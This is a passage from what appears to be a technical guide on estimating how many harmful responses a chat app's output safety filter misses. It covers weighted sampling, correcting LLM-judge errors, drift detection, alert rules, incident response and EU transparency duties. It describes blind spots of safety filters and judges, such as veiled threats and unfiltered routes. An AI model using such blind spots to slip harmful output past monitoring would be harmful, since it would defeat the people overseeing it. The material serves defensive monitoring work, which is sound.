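| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 4 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 180,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,790,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 4,895 | 0 | 4,895 | 0 |
| Total | 9,990,000 | 10,000 | | 16 | | 120 |

Each response's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. People read one in four responses in the top band, so each miss they find there counts as four. The weighted estimate is 120 misses, which gives a recall of 900/1,020, or 88%. If the operator ignored the weights and treated the 10,000 responses as a random sample, it would estimate about 16,000 misses and a recall of 5%. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that sampling by score band greatly reduces the labelling needed to estimate recall.

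The lowest band is worth sampling even though people read 2,000 responses there and found nothing, because a new kind of threat, such as "I'll send flowers", might score only 0.02. If there are 5,000 such messages a day, readers will find about one a day in the lowest band. An operator that skipped the band would never find any, and its estimate would stay near 120. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) gives the general condition that every item must have some chance of selection. It also warns that the confidence scores of many neural networks are unreliable, particularly for rare categories.

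The lowest band also makes the estimate unstable. A single miss there would have added 4,895 to the estimated daily misses and lowered the estimated recall to 15%. Even with no misses found, a sample of 2,000 responses is consistent with up to 14,700 misses a day in that band. After a month of samples with no misses, this upper limit would fall to about 490 a day, but recall at that limit would still be only about 60%. The operator should combine many days of samples and report the upper limit for the lowest band next to the estimate.

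### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run every day for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to posts that violate a policy. In the standard configuration, a post's chance of selection is proportional to:

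views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models. It affects only which posts the system samples, and the estimate weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection. Because of the constant, even a post with a very low score can enter the sample. With a constant of 0.01, for example, a post that scores 0.4 is about 29 times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular one that scores 0.004.

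Pinterest gives posts without a score a substitute value, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample. An output filter needs the same rule, because a sample of only scored responses would leave out every response the classifier never checked, including all the traffic on a route where somebody had switched the classifier off. Pinterest also weights posts by views, which matters less for a chatbot because most responses have one reader.

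Pinterest also uses a single daily sample to make separate estimates by country, content age and the part of the site where people saw the content. The chat app's operator could estimate misses by route and language in the same way, although a sample with 16 misses would give very rough figures for each. Pinterest keeps its rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other evidence.

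### User reports and second detectors

User reports are easy to collect and can reveal a new phrase within hours, but they are a biased sample of misses. Dobi and colleagues note that users under-report many harms and that some don't report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the measured share of violating views correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. The problem is probably worse for a chatbot. The user who asked for a message to a former partner wanted the threat, and the former partner may not know that an app wrote it. Users are more likely to report a response that upsets them.

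A second classifier can also search the unflagged responses, with people checking what it flags. This finds real misses, but only those that the second classifier recognises. It is also risky to use the overlap between the two classifiers to estimate recall. Suppose there are 800 explicit threats and 200 veiled ones:

| | Explicit threats | Veiled threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All threats | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
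| Caught by the filter | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Caught by the second classifier | 600 | 10 | 610 |
| Caught by both | 585 | 6 | 591 |

The operator knows only the last three totals. The filter caught 591 of the 610 threats that the second classifier found, which suggests a recall of 97%. The true recall is 90%. The estimate is too high because both classifiers tend to miss veiled threats, so the second one mostly finds threats that the filter also catches. A classifier from another supplier may still share this weakness if both suppliers trained on similar data.

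### Correcting a judge's errors

People can read only a small part of the traffic, so some operators use a language model to label the rest. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut Pinterest's labelling costs by more than 90% and made labelling about 15 times faster, with decisions of comparable quality. But the model also makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a few false alarms can distort the estimate.

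The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, estimates the true rate from the share of items that the judge flags:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the judge's recall, and specificity is 1 minus its false-positive rate. Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 0.15% of responses. The formula gives a violation rate of (0.0015 − 0.001) / 0.799, or about 0.063%. In a million responses, the judge flags 1,500. About 1,000 of these are false alarms, because it wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted responses. The other 500 or so are real violations. Since the judge catches 80% of violations, there are about 626 in total.

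The answer depends heavily on the assumed specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Implied true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.188% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% |
| 99.9% | 0.063% |
| 99.85% | 0% |
| 99.8% | −0.063% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity can double the estimated rate or reduce it to zero. Sensitivity affects the estimate far less. Lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only to 0.072%, and increasing it to 90% reduces the estimate only to 0.056%.

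Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelling. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 permitted responses, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The true rate of violations could be anything from zero to about 0.12%. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 96,000 permitted responses.

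*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula produces an impossible negative rate whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. In simulated antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that changing negative results to zero was the main reason the method overestimated low rates when specificity was 95% or less. An operator that averages daily estimates over a month should therefore keep the negative ones in the average.

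Pinterest tries to avoid needing the correction by choosing instructions for its judge that keep false positives low. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally, and applies the correction when the judge's false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, the measured rate in the example would need correcting, since the judge's false-positive rate is two thirds of it.

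### Using the judge to choose what people read

The correction helps little with unflagged responses, where only 1 in 100,000 is a violation. The same judge would flag about 10,080 of the 10 million, and only about 80 of those flags would be real misses. No realistic measurement of specificity could separate those 80 from the 10,000 false alarms.

People can separate the misses from the false alarms by reading all 10,080 responses the judge flagged. Reading 10,000 random responses would take about as much work but find only 0.1 misses on average, instead of 80. Dividing 80 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimate of 100 misses. Because people remove the false alarms, the judge's specificity affects only how much they have to read. If 10,080 responses are too many, the judge can run on a random tenth of the traffic.

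This estimate still depends on the judge's sensitivity to violations that the filter missed, which may be well below its sensitivity to violations in general. If the filter misses 100 violations and the judge catches only 40 of them, people will find 40. An operator that assumes the judge's general sensitivity of 0.8 will divide 40 by 0.8 and estimate 50 misses. The best available check is to run the judge on past misses that people found without its help.

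### Judges that notice but do not count

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People confirmed 23 separate defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic quality check failed none of the conversations. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this result, because a check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

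In 125 of 220 conversations, the language model used as a judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Its scores did not affect the final check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

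The zero therefore reflects how the team had connected the parts more than what the judge could recognise. A safety judge can fail in the same way if it has no category for veiled threats, or if its verdicts go into a field that nobody counts. The operator should send known violations through the whole judging process and check that they appear in the final figures. Zhang and colleagues also found that the system was worst at defects that depend on several turns of a conversation, so a safety judge should get the earlier messages as well as the response.

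A judge's accuracy can also change with the model whose responses it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and scored each judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this score, so a score of 0.09 magnifies any error in the flagged share about 11 times.

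Reusing one calibration for both models could even make the less accurate model appear better with high confidence. An operator that switches the model behind its app should therefore measure its judge again on the new model's responses before comparing miss counts from before and after the change.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error without separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the method's confidence intervals are valid whatever model makes the predictions. The operator needs a random subset of responses labelled by both people and the judge.

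Suppose the judge flags 0.15% of a million responses. People label another 50,000, chosen at random, and find violations in 35 (0.07%). The judge flags 80 of the same 50,000 (0.16%), so it overstates the rate by 0.09 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.15% gives an estimated violation rate of 0.06%.

The human labels alone would have given 0.07%. The judge's results lower the estimate because it flagged slightly more in the subset than in the million, a hint that the subset happened to contain more violations than usual. Whether this makes the estimate more precise depends on how good the judge is. In Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, there are variance formulas for each method. For the judge in the example and a true rate of 0.063%, they give these margins:

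| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.022 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.038 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.030 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.019 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and the table shows the same. But at this low rate, both are less precise than ignoring the judge, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. *PPI++* (2023) warns that the original method can do worse than human labels alone when the predictions are inaccurate. The paper's improved version limits the judge's influence to what the judge's accuracy justifies. In the example, it would apply about a third of the judge's adjustment, for an estimate of 0.067%.

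Prediction-powered inference improves only slightly on human labels alone, and people still have to label 50,000 responses. For rare violations, an operator will usually gain more by better selecting which responses people read than by correcting the judge's totals. The method is more useful for common problems, such as needless refusals.

### What scores and flag rates can reveal

Some monitoring methods need no labels. They track changes in what users write, in the classifier's scores or in the share of responses it flags. These methods are fast and inexpensive to run, but they don't measure recall.

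The flag rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose the large app's filter flagged 10,000 responses a day last month and now flags 9,700. Two very different changes would produce the same fall:

| | Violations | Recall | Real violations flagged | False alarms | All flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Less harm | 667 | 90% | 600 | 9,100 | 9,700 | 67 |
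| More misses | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 9,100 | 9,700 | 400 |

In the second row, users see fewer violations than before, and in the third they see four times as many. Wei and colleagues make the same point about takedown counts on social media, which can rise because of more hate speech, stricter moderation or a new policy. The operator can tell the two cases apart by rerunning the fixed test set and sending marked test items through the app. If both give normal results, the filter is probably unchanged, and people need to label a new sample of live traffic.

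Changes in a filter's confidence scores can reveal a large shift in content. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, compared a classifier's confidence on new data with its confidence on a test set. To simulate drift, they left one kind of image out of the training data and added it to the new data in growing amounts. Their method detected only the larger amounts. In one example with photographs, it began to detect the drift when the unfamiliar images made up 7% of the data. A new kind of threat in 1 of every 10,000 responses would be far too rare to change the overall scores in this way.

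Score monitoring also produces false alarms. If thousands of students start using the chat app for history essays, the scores for violence may rise while recall stays the same.

### D3M and disagreement between models

D3M is a method designed to ignore such harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, start from the idea that different models fitted to the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on inputs where they are likely to be wrong. The method has three steps:

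1. The developer trains a classifier whose last layer represents many slightly different versions of the model.
2. On batches of familiar data, D3M records how often the version that differs most from the main model disagrees with it.
3. After deployment, D3M repeats this on new, unlabelled batches. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of the familiar batches.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew that accuracy had fallen. The table shows how often D3M and two other methods raised an alarm from a batch of 50 items:

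| Data | D3M | Detectron | Classifier two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Everyday photographs | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue images | 99% | 96% | 59% |

Detectron also measures disagreement, but it needs the original training data and further training after deployment. The two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old data from new. D3M was the best of the three only on tissue images, but its worst result was better than the two-sample test's result on photographs. D3M's results on heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 points across runs. With batches of 10 items, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on heart disease and 40% on photographs.

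Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test whether D3M ignores harmless changes. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths. Its accuracy barely fell in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on more and more patients of other ages, its accuracy clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

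Output filters would be harder to monitor this way. If 1 in 10,000 responses contained a violation, only about 1 in 200 batches of 50 responses would include one, so disagreement would mostly measure how the models handle harmless text. D3M also needs a specially trained last layer, which operators usually can't add to a classifier they rent.

### When the meaning changes but the words do not

Methods that monitor inputs fail when the inputs look the same but mean something different. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated this with data from a survey of technology workers. Their classifier predicted whether a person had sought treatment for a mental health condition and relied mainly on whether the person said the condition interfered with their work. In the simulation, people kept giving the same answers to this question but became less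 and less likely to seek treatment.

Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 over 20 steps, and no monitor gave a reliable warning. One tracked overall patterns in the answers and never raised an alarm. Another tracked the largest change in any of the 22 survey questions and raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 measurements. But its alarms began when the drift was still negligible and did not track the size of the drift, so the researchers attribute them to chance.

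Lafrance and colleagues describe recall as stable, but their detailed results show a fall from 0.83 to 0.73. In a safety filter, the same fall would raise the miss rate from 17% to 27%.

The simulation deliberately left the inputs unchanged, so it is unsurprising that input monitors failed. But language can change in the same way. If "I'll send flowers" becomes a threat, the same words need a different label.

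Monitoring with labels did work in the simulation, provided that the labels arrived quickly. The researchers set an alarm for a fall in precision of more than five points, with each step representing about 1.7 days:

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6 (about day 10) |
| One week | Step 10 (about day 17) |
| One month | None |
| One year | None |

The simulation lasted only about 33 days, so a month's delay in labeling left almost no time for an alarm. But even a one-week delay postponed the alarm by a week while the classifier got worse. In medicine the delay is often unavoidable, because doctors have to wait for the outcome. People can label a chatbot's response the day the model writes it, so for an output filter the delay depends mostly on staffing.

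Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Lafrance and colleagues tested a safety filter. Their results are a good reason not to rely on label-free monitoring alone, but they don't show how often it would fail for threats or self-harm.

### Limits on reading users' conversations

Labelling live traffic means people read conversations that users may have thought were private. Somebody who asks a chatbot about self-harm may never have told anyone else. Privacy law, the operator's own promises and its contracts with business customers can all restrict who reads these conversations and how long the operator keeps them. The operator should get legal advice before sampling, and tell users in plain language that staff may read some responses.

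The following precautions are recommendations rather than any one company's documented practice. Readers should see invented names and addresses, as in the test set. They should get only the response at first, and open the earlier messages only if they can't label it without them. The operator should log every access and delete the text after a fixed period. It should keep the label, the score and the chance of selection, which are all it needs to recalculate the estimate. It should not move sampled conversations into a permanent test set unless its privacy terms allow that.

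Better sampling also protects privacy, since reviewers read fewer conversations for each miss they find. But it concentrates their reading on the most sensitive conversations. A judge that selects 10,080 responses out of 10 million will select many from users in distress, so these reviewers need stricter rules than those who read a random sample.

Privacy limits can also bias the estimate. Suppose contracts with business customers forbid the operator to read 30% of the app's responses, and sampling the other 70% gives an estimate of 120 misses a day. Scaling this up to 171 for the whole app assumes that both groups have the same miss rate, which nobody has checked. The operator should report 120 misses a day for the traffic it can read and list the other 30% as unmeasured.

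For traffic the operator can't read, a judge could run inside the customer's system and return only counts. But the operator couldn't check the judge for mistakes unless the customer's staff labelled some of the responses.

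## Setting alerts and acting on them

The chat app's operator now has a signed test set, a count of checked responses for each route and an estimate of misses in live traffic. Each can reveal a different fault, so the operator sets up four alerts and names a person to respond to each. The limits and response times below are recommendations.

| Alert | Trigger | First response | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
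| Failed signature check | The test files do not match the signed manifest | Stop the test and publish no result | Before the next release |
| Route without coverage | The classifier checked fewer than 99.9% of a route's responses | Restore the filter or close the route | Within minutes, day or night |
| Worse score on the test set | Recall in a category breaks one of its limits | Hold the update or go back to the old version | The same day |
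| Worse estimate from live traffic | Misses build up faster than the usual rate explains | Find out whether the filter or the content changed | Within a few days |

A single "filter health" score would hide some of these faults, just as an average over all routes can hide one with no filter.

The operator should also test the alerts. It can raise the threshold for threats to 0.8 in a copy of the app, run the usual test and check that the right person gets the alert.

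### Floors and tolerated drops

For each category, the operator sets two limits before it sees any results. The floor is the lowest recall it will accept. The tolerated drop is the furthest recall may fall below that of the last approved version. The chat app's limits might be:

| Category | Approved recall | Floor | Largest tolerated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 96% | 90% | 4 points |
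| Sexual content | 95% | 90% | 4 points |
| Threats | 90% | 85% | 3 points |

If the operator sets only a floor for recall, recall for harassment could fall from 96% to 91% in one update without an alert. A limit on the drop per update, used alone, could allow five successive two-point drops, a total of ten points. The operator can catch such a slow decline earlier by also comparing each version with a fixed older one, such as the first version it approved.

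The table omits self-harm because the test set has only 20 self-harm items, so with a tolerated drop of three points, a single additional miss would trigger an alert.

*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) recommends writing requirements as limits on measured rates, because one wrong answer rarely shows that a model has a fault. Its example is a customer-service chatbot that passes 5% of calls to staff on average and is unlikely to pass on more than 10%. An operator can make its recall floor similarly strict by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the measured recall, to stay above it. A classifier that catches 270 of 300 threats meets a floor of 85%, because its interval starts at 86.1%. One that catches 258 has a measured recall of 86% but fails, because its interval starts at 81.6%.

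### Comparing two versions on the same items

Those two results could come from two versions of one classifier. Suppose the operator has collected 300 threats, and the old version catches 270 while the new one catches 258. Recall has fallen by four points, which breaks the three-point limit, but the fall might be luck. To judge that, the operator compares the verdicts item by item:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
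|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 252 | 18 | 270 |
| Old version misses | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 258 | 42 | 300 |

The two versions agree on 276 items, so those items don't show which version is better. On the other 24, the new version lost 18 threats and gained 6. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 items would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would be about 2.3%. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, and 0.023 is its two-sided p-value.

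An unpaired comparison treats the results as if they came from two different sets of 300 threats, so it has to allow for one set being harder than the other. That can't happen when both versions get the same items. The unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.13, and an operator who used it might dismiss the drop as chance.

A rough 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, so the true drop may be smaller than the three points the operator tolerates or more than twice as large. The p-value does not measure the size of the drop. Like the confidence intervals, the test assumes independent items, so the evidence of a drop is weaker if many of the lost threats are rewordings of one message.

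### Testing twelve categories at once

An operator with 12 categories runs 12 such tests on every update. If nothing has changed and each of w independent tests has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of no false alarm is (1 − α)ʷ (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020, *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*). With 12 tests at 5%, this is 0.95¹², or 54%, so about 46% of runs have at least one false alarm. An operator who tests a new version every week would have false alarms in about 24 runs a year. The exact McNemar test gives fewer false alarms because its real rate is usually below 5%. With 24 changed items in each category, the rate is 2.3%, and about 24% of runs would have a false alarm.

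The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each category needs a p-value below 0.42%. This limits runs with at least one false alarm to no more than 5%. But it would also suppress the alert for threats, whose p-value of 2.3% is well above 0.42%. With six gains, the new version would have to lose 22 threats to trigger the alert, a fall in recall of more than five points.

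The operator can instead divide the 5% unequally. If it gives 2.5% to threats and splits the other 2.5% equally among the remaining 11 categories, the total risk of a false alarm is no higher than with the ordinary correction, and the drop in the example triggers an alert. The drawback is a stricter limit for the other categories, about 0.23% each. The operator has to choose the shares before the test, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can decide whether almost any result triggers an alert.

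### When a missed drop costs more than a false alarm

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a missed drop in accuracy does and how much work a false alarm creates. Suppose the app produces a million responses a day, of which 500 contain threats. A real four-point drop in the detection rate lets through 20 more threats a day, or 600 if nobody notices for a month. A false alarm delays an update and takes perhaps two days of an engineer's time. Even if only one alarm in ten is real, investigating all of them prevents an average of 60 missed threats per alarm. That is probably worth two days' work for threats, but it may not be for mild insults.

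Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, by contrast, score detection methods with a penalty that, in their illustration, is twice as large for a false alarm as for never detecting a change. They reason that people may have to retrain a model or recheck its data after every alarm. That weighting makes sense where responding takes a lot of work and a late detection does little harm. An operator whose first response is to keep using the old classifier for another day can tolerate many more false alarms.

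Too many alarms are still a problem, because people stop investigating them properly. To help tell real drops from false alarms, the operator can hold the update after the first alert and run both versions on 300 other threats, such as the reserve. Requiring a p-value below 5% in both tests would reduce false alarms to about 3% of runs. But a single test on 300 items detects a real drop of this size only about six times in ten, so both tests would detect it only about four times in ten.

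It is therefore better to use the second test to cancel an alarm than to require it to confirm one. A result of 10 lost and 9 gained suggests that the first result was luck. A result of 14 lost and 7 gained has a p-value of 0.19, too high to confirm the alarm on its own, but it shows twice as many losses as gains, which is consistent with the first result, so the operator should keep holding the update.

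### The cumulative-sum rule for live audits

An operator can compare results from before and after the release of a new classifier, but live traffic can become harder to classify on any day, so the operator has to keep checking for that. Repeating an ordinary significance test as the sample grows raises the chance of a false alarm. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which the data never drifted and a test was repeated 81 times as new values arrived, each time at the 5% level. About 23% of the simulations produced at least one false alarm.

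A cumulative-sum rule, often called CUSUM, is designed for repeated checks. The operator keeps a running total for each category and updates it after every labelled violation. To detect a miss rate that rises from 10% to 20%, the rule is:

- Start at zero.
- Add 0.693 for each miss.
- Subtract 0.118 for each catch, but never go below zero.
- Raise an alert when the total reaches 3.

Each step is the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability at a 20% miss rate divided by its probability at a 10% miss rate. A miss is twice as likely at 20%, so its step is ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693. A catch is slightly less likely, so its step is ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.

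About six catches cancel one miss. At a miss rate of 10%, there are nine catches for every miss, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 20%, there are only four, so the total rises by 0.693 − 4 × 0.118, or about 0.22, for every five violations. Five misses in a row would raise the total from zero to 3.47 and trigger the alert.

At a miss rate of 20%, the total takes about 53 labelled violations on average to reach the limit of 3. Dividing the limit by the average rise of 0.044 per violation gives a higher figure, roughly 68. The real average is lower because the total can't go below zero, so a run of catches at the start does not hold it back.

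A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. The approximate averages, in labelled violations, are:

| Limit | Wait for an alert at a 20% miss rate | Interval between false alarms at a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 630 |
| 4 | 75 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 97 | 5,300 |

To choose a limit, the operator first decides how often it can tolerate a false alarm. Suppose people label 50 real threats a week. A limit of 3 would cause a false alarm about every 13 weeks. Allowing only one a year, or one per 2,600 threats, requires a limit of about 4.3. At a 20% miss rate, the average wait for an alert is then about 82 threats, or less than two weeks.

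Twelve categories with the same limit would together produce 12 times as many false alarms as one category. If each category had 50 labelled violations a week, the operator would need a limit of about 6.7 to keep the total to one false alarm a year, and the wait would grow to about 136 violations.

The starting miss rate must also be accurate. If the filter has always missed 12% of threats rather than the assumed 10%, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about every 280 violations instead of every 630.

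The rule also assumes that misses and catches are equally likely to enter the audit. If people label every flagged response but only a few unflagged ones, the audit will contain too few misses and the total may never rise. The operator can discard some labelled catches at random to make the chances equal. This leaves few violations in rare categories, so the operator may have to rely on the test set for quick alerts there and use live audits to find slow changes.

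Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues use the change point model, which does not need the two miss rates in advance. It splits the past results at every possible date, compares the results before and after each split, and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a limit that grows over time. It also estimates when the change began. A cumulative sum gives a rough date too, which is probably around the last time the total was at zero. The operator needs this date to decide how much past output to scan again.

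### From an alert to its cause

Suppose the supplier replaces the classifier without notice, and ten days later a test shows the drop from 270 to 258. The operator first verifies the test set's signature and version, because an altered set could produce the same drop.

Next, the operator tries to reproduce the result by running both versions again on the same items. If the old version is no longer available, the saved verdicts from the last test are the best substitute. The operator also runs the new version several times to check whether 18 losses exceed its usual variation between runs.

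An approver then reads the 18 lost threats. If 14 of them are in letters of several pages, although only 40 of the 300 items are that long, the classifier may no longer be receiving the last page. If the lost threats are short and veiled instead, the new training is a more likely cause. The approver should also read the six gains, because they can show what the update was meant to improve.

To find what changed, the operator compares the signed records of the last good test and the bad one. If several things changed, it reverses them one at a time. Here it might find that the new version accepts only 500 words instead of 2,000. If restoring the old limit in a test copy lets the filter catch 13 of the 14 long threats again, the input limit is the likely cause of most of the drop.

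Once the operator has confirmed that a route has no filter, it should immediately close the route or restore the filter, and look for the cause afterwards.

### What containment costs

Until the repair is ready, the operator has to limit the damage. The table shows the consequences of each choice for threats, per million responses. The second and third rows use the earlier tuning results, in which lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the flagged share of permitted responses from 1.5% to 5%.

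| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the old version | Catches about 30 threats that the new version misses | Misses about 10 that only the new version catches, and loses its other improvements |
| Lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 | Catches about 20 more threats | About 35,000 more needless refusals |
| Send responses that score 0.2 to 0.3 to human reviewers | Catches up to 20 more threats | About 290 hours of reading, at 30 seconds each, and a delay for every response they read |
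| Close the route | Stops every threat on it | Everyone who uses the route loses the service |

Rolling back is usually the best choice if a new version caused the drop and the old one still works. It does not help if the drop came from a change in the content, because the old version will probably miss the new kind of threat too. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old version, so the operator should ask for a contract term that keeps both versions available for a period.

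A lower threshold helps only with threats that score just below the old one. It would achieve little here, because a classifier that never receives the last page of a letter will give the letter a low score. Human review of middling scores has the same weakness and also exposes more private conversations to staff. If there are few enough long responses, the operator could send all of them to reviewers instead.

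### Rescanning, repairing and confirming

Containment protects future users but doesn't address the threats that got through in the past ten days. At a million responses a day, about 5,000 responses contained threats over that period, and the new version missed 14% of them, or 700. If the operator runs the old version on the stored responses, it should find about 300 of these. It will miss the other 400, which are the 8% of threats that both versions miss. Anthropic's retrospective scan of its contractor conversations had a similar limitation, since a scan finds only what the scanning model can detect. A different supplier's classifier might find some of the 400.

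People then read what the scan flags, starting with the highest scores. The operator should decide beforehand how these reviewers will respond to a serious threat, including when to contact the user or the police, and should get legal advice on both. The operator can't rescan deleted conversations, so a short retention period protects privacy but limits what a scan can find.

The repair depends on the cause. In the example, the operator restores the longer input limit, or splits long responses into overlapping parts and checks each one. If the cause is poor training, the supplier trains the classifier on new examples of the kind it missed, not on the 18 lost items.

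Finally, the operator tests the repair on items that nobody used to diagnose or fix the fault. If the repaired filter catches 55 of 60 newly collected threats in long letters, recall is 92%, with a Wilson interval of about 82% to 96%. The operator also reruns the tests for all categories and routes, because a longer input limit could slow the classifier and cause more time-outs. The operator then signs the new results, resets the running total to zero and records the alert, its cause and the repair.

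### Duties to publish error rates

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires providers of intermediary services, such as hosting services and social media platforms, to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

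The Act does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues warned that providers could choose whichever measure and test data favoured them, and argued that accuracy should mean precision and recall. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later introduced a reporting template with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier. Providers may also report separate figures for text, images, audio and video. The instructions for these rows do not require a breakdown by type of harm, so a provider can combine threats and insults in one recall figure.

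Another difficulty is that the template requires recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, that would always be 100%, as would recall calculated only from the chat app's flagged responses. To calculate recall for all violations, providers need people to label some of the content that the system left up. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) notes that providers must also describe how they calculated each indicator, which should at least let readers find out which kind of recall was reported.

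*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first transparency reports that used the template, from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. All eight platforms had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency and completeness of their data.

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy information published under the Act essentially meaningless. He shows how little we can learn from counts alone. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta was probably removing more permitted content. Nobody outside the company could work out how much more, because many users don't appeal. Davy thinks ordinary reports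 are unlikely to include precision and recall. The template does have rows for both, so he may be too pessimistic, but the rows are of little use without rules on which content to test.

It is also unclear how far the duty covers output filters. The Act defines content moderation as action against content that users provide, but a chatbot's answer comes from the operator's own model. OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 mainly describes the moderation of accounts, shared conversations and the customised chatbots that users build. Its section on accuracy and error rates gives a 42% improvement in the area under the precision–recall curve for a new moderation model, but no error rate. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself among the services covered, but it contains no accuracy figures and refers readers to separate data files.

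On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with stricter duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's web search, which many conversations don't use. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the question is open. The designation also lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Such a request could cover recall by category, which the public template does not require.
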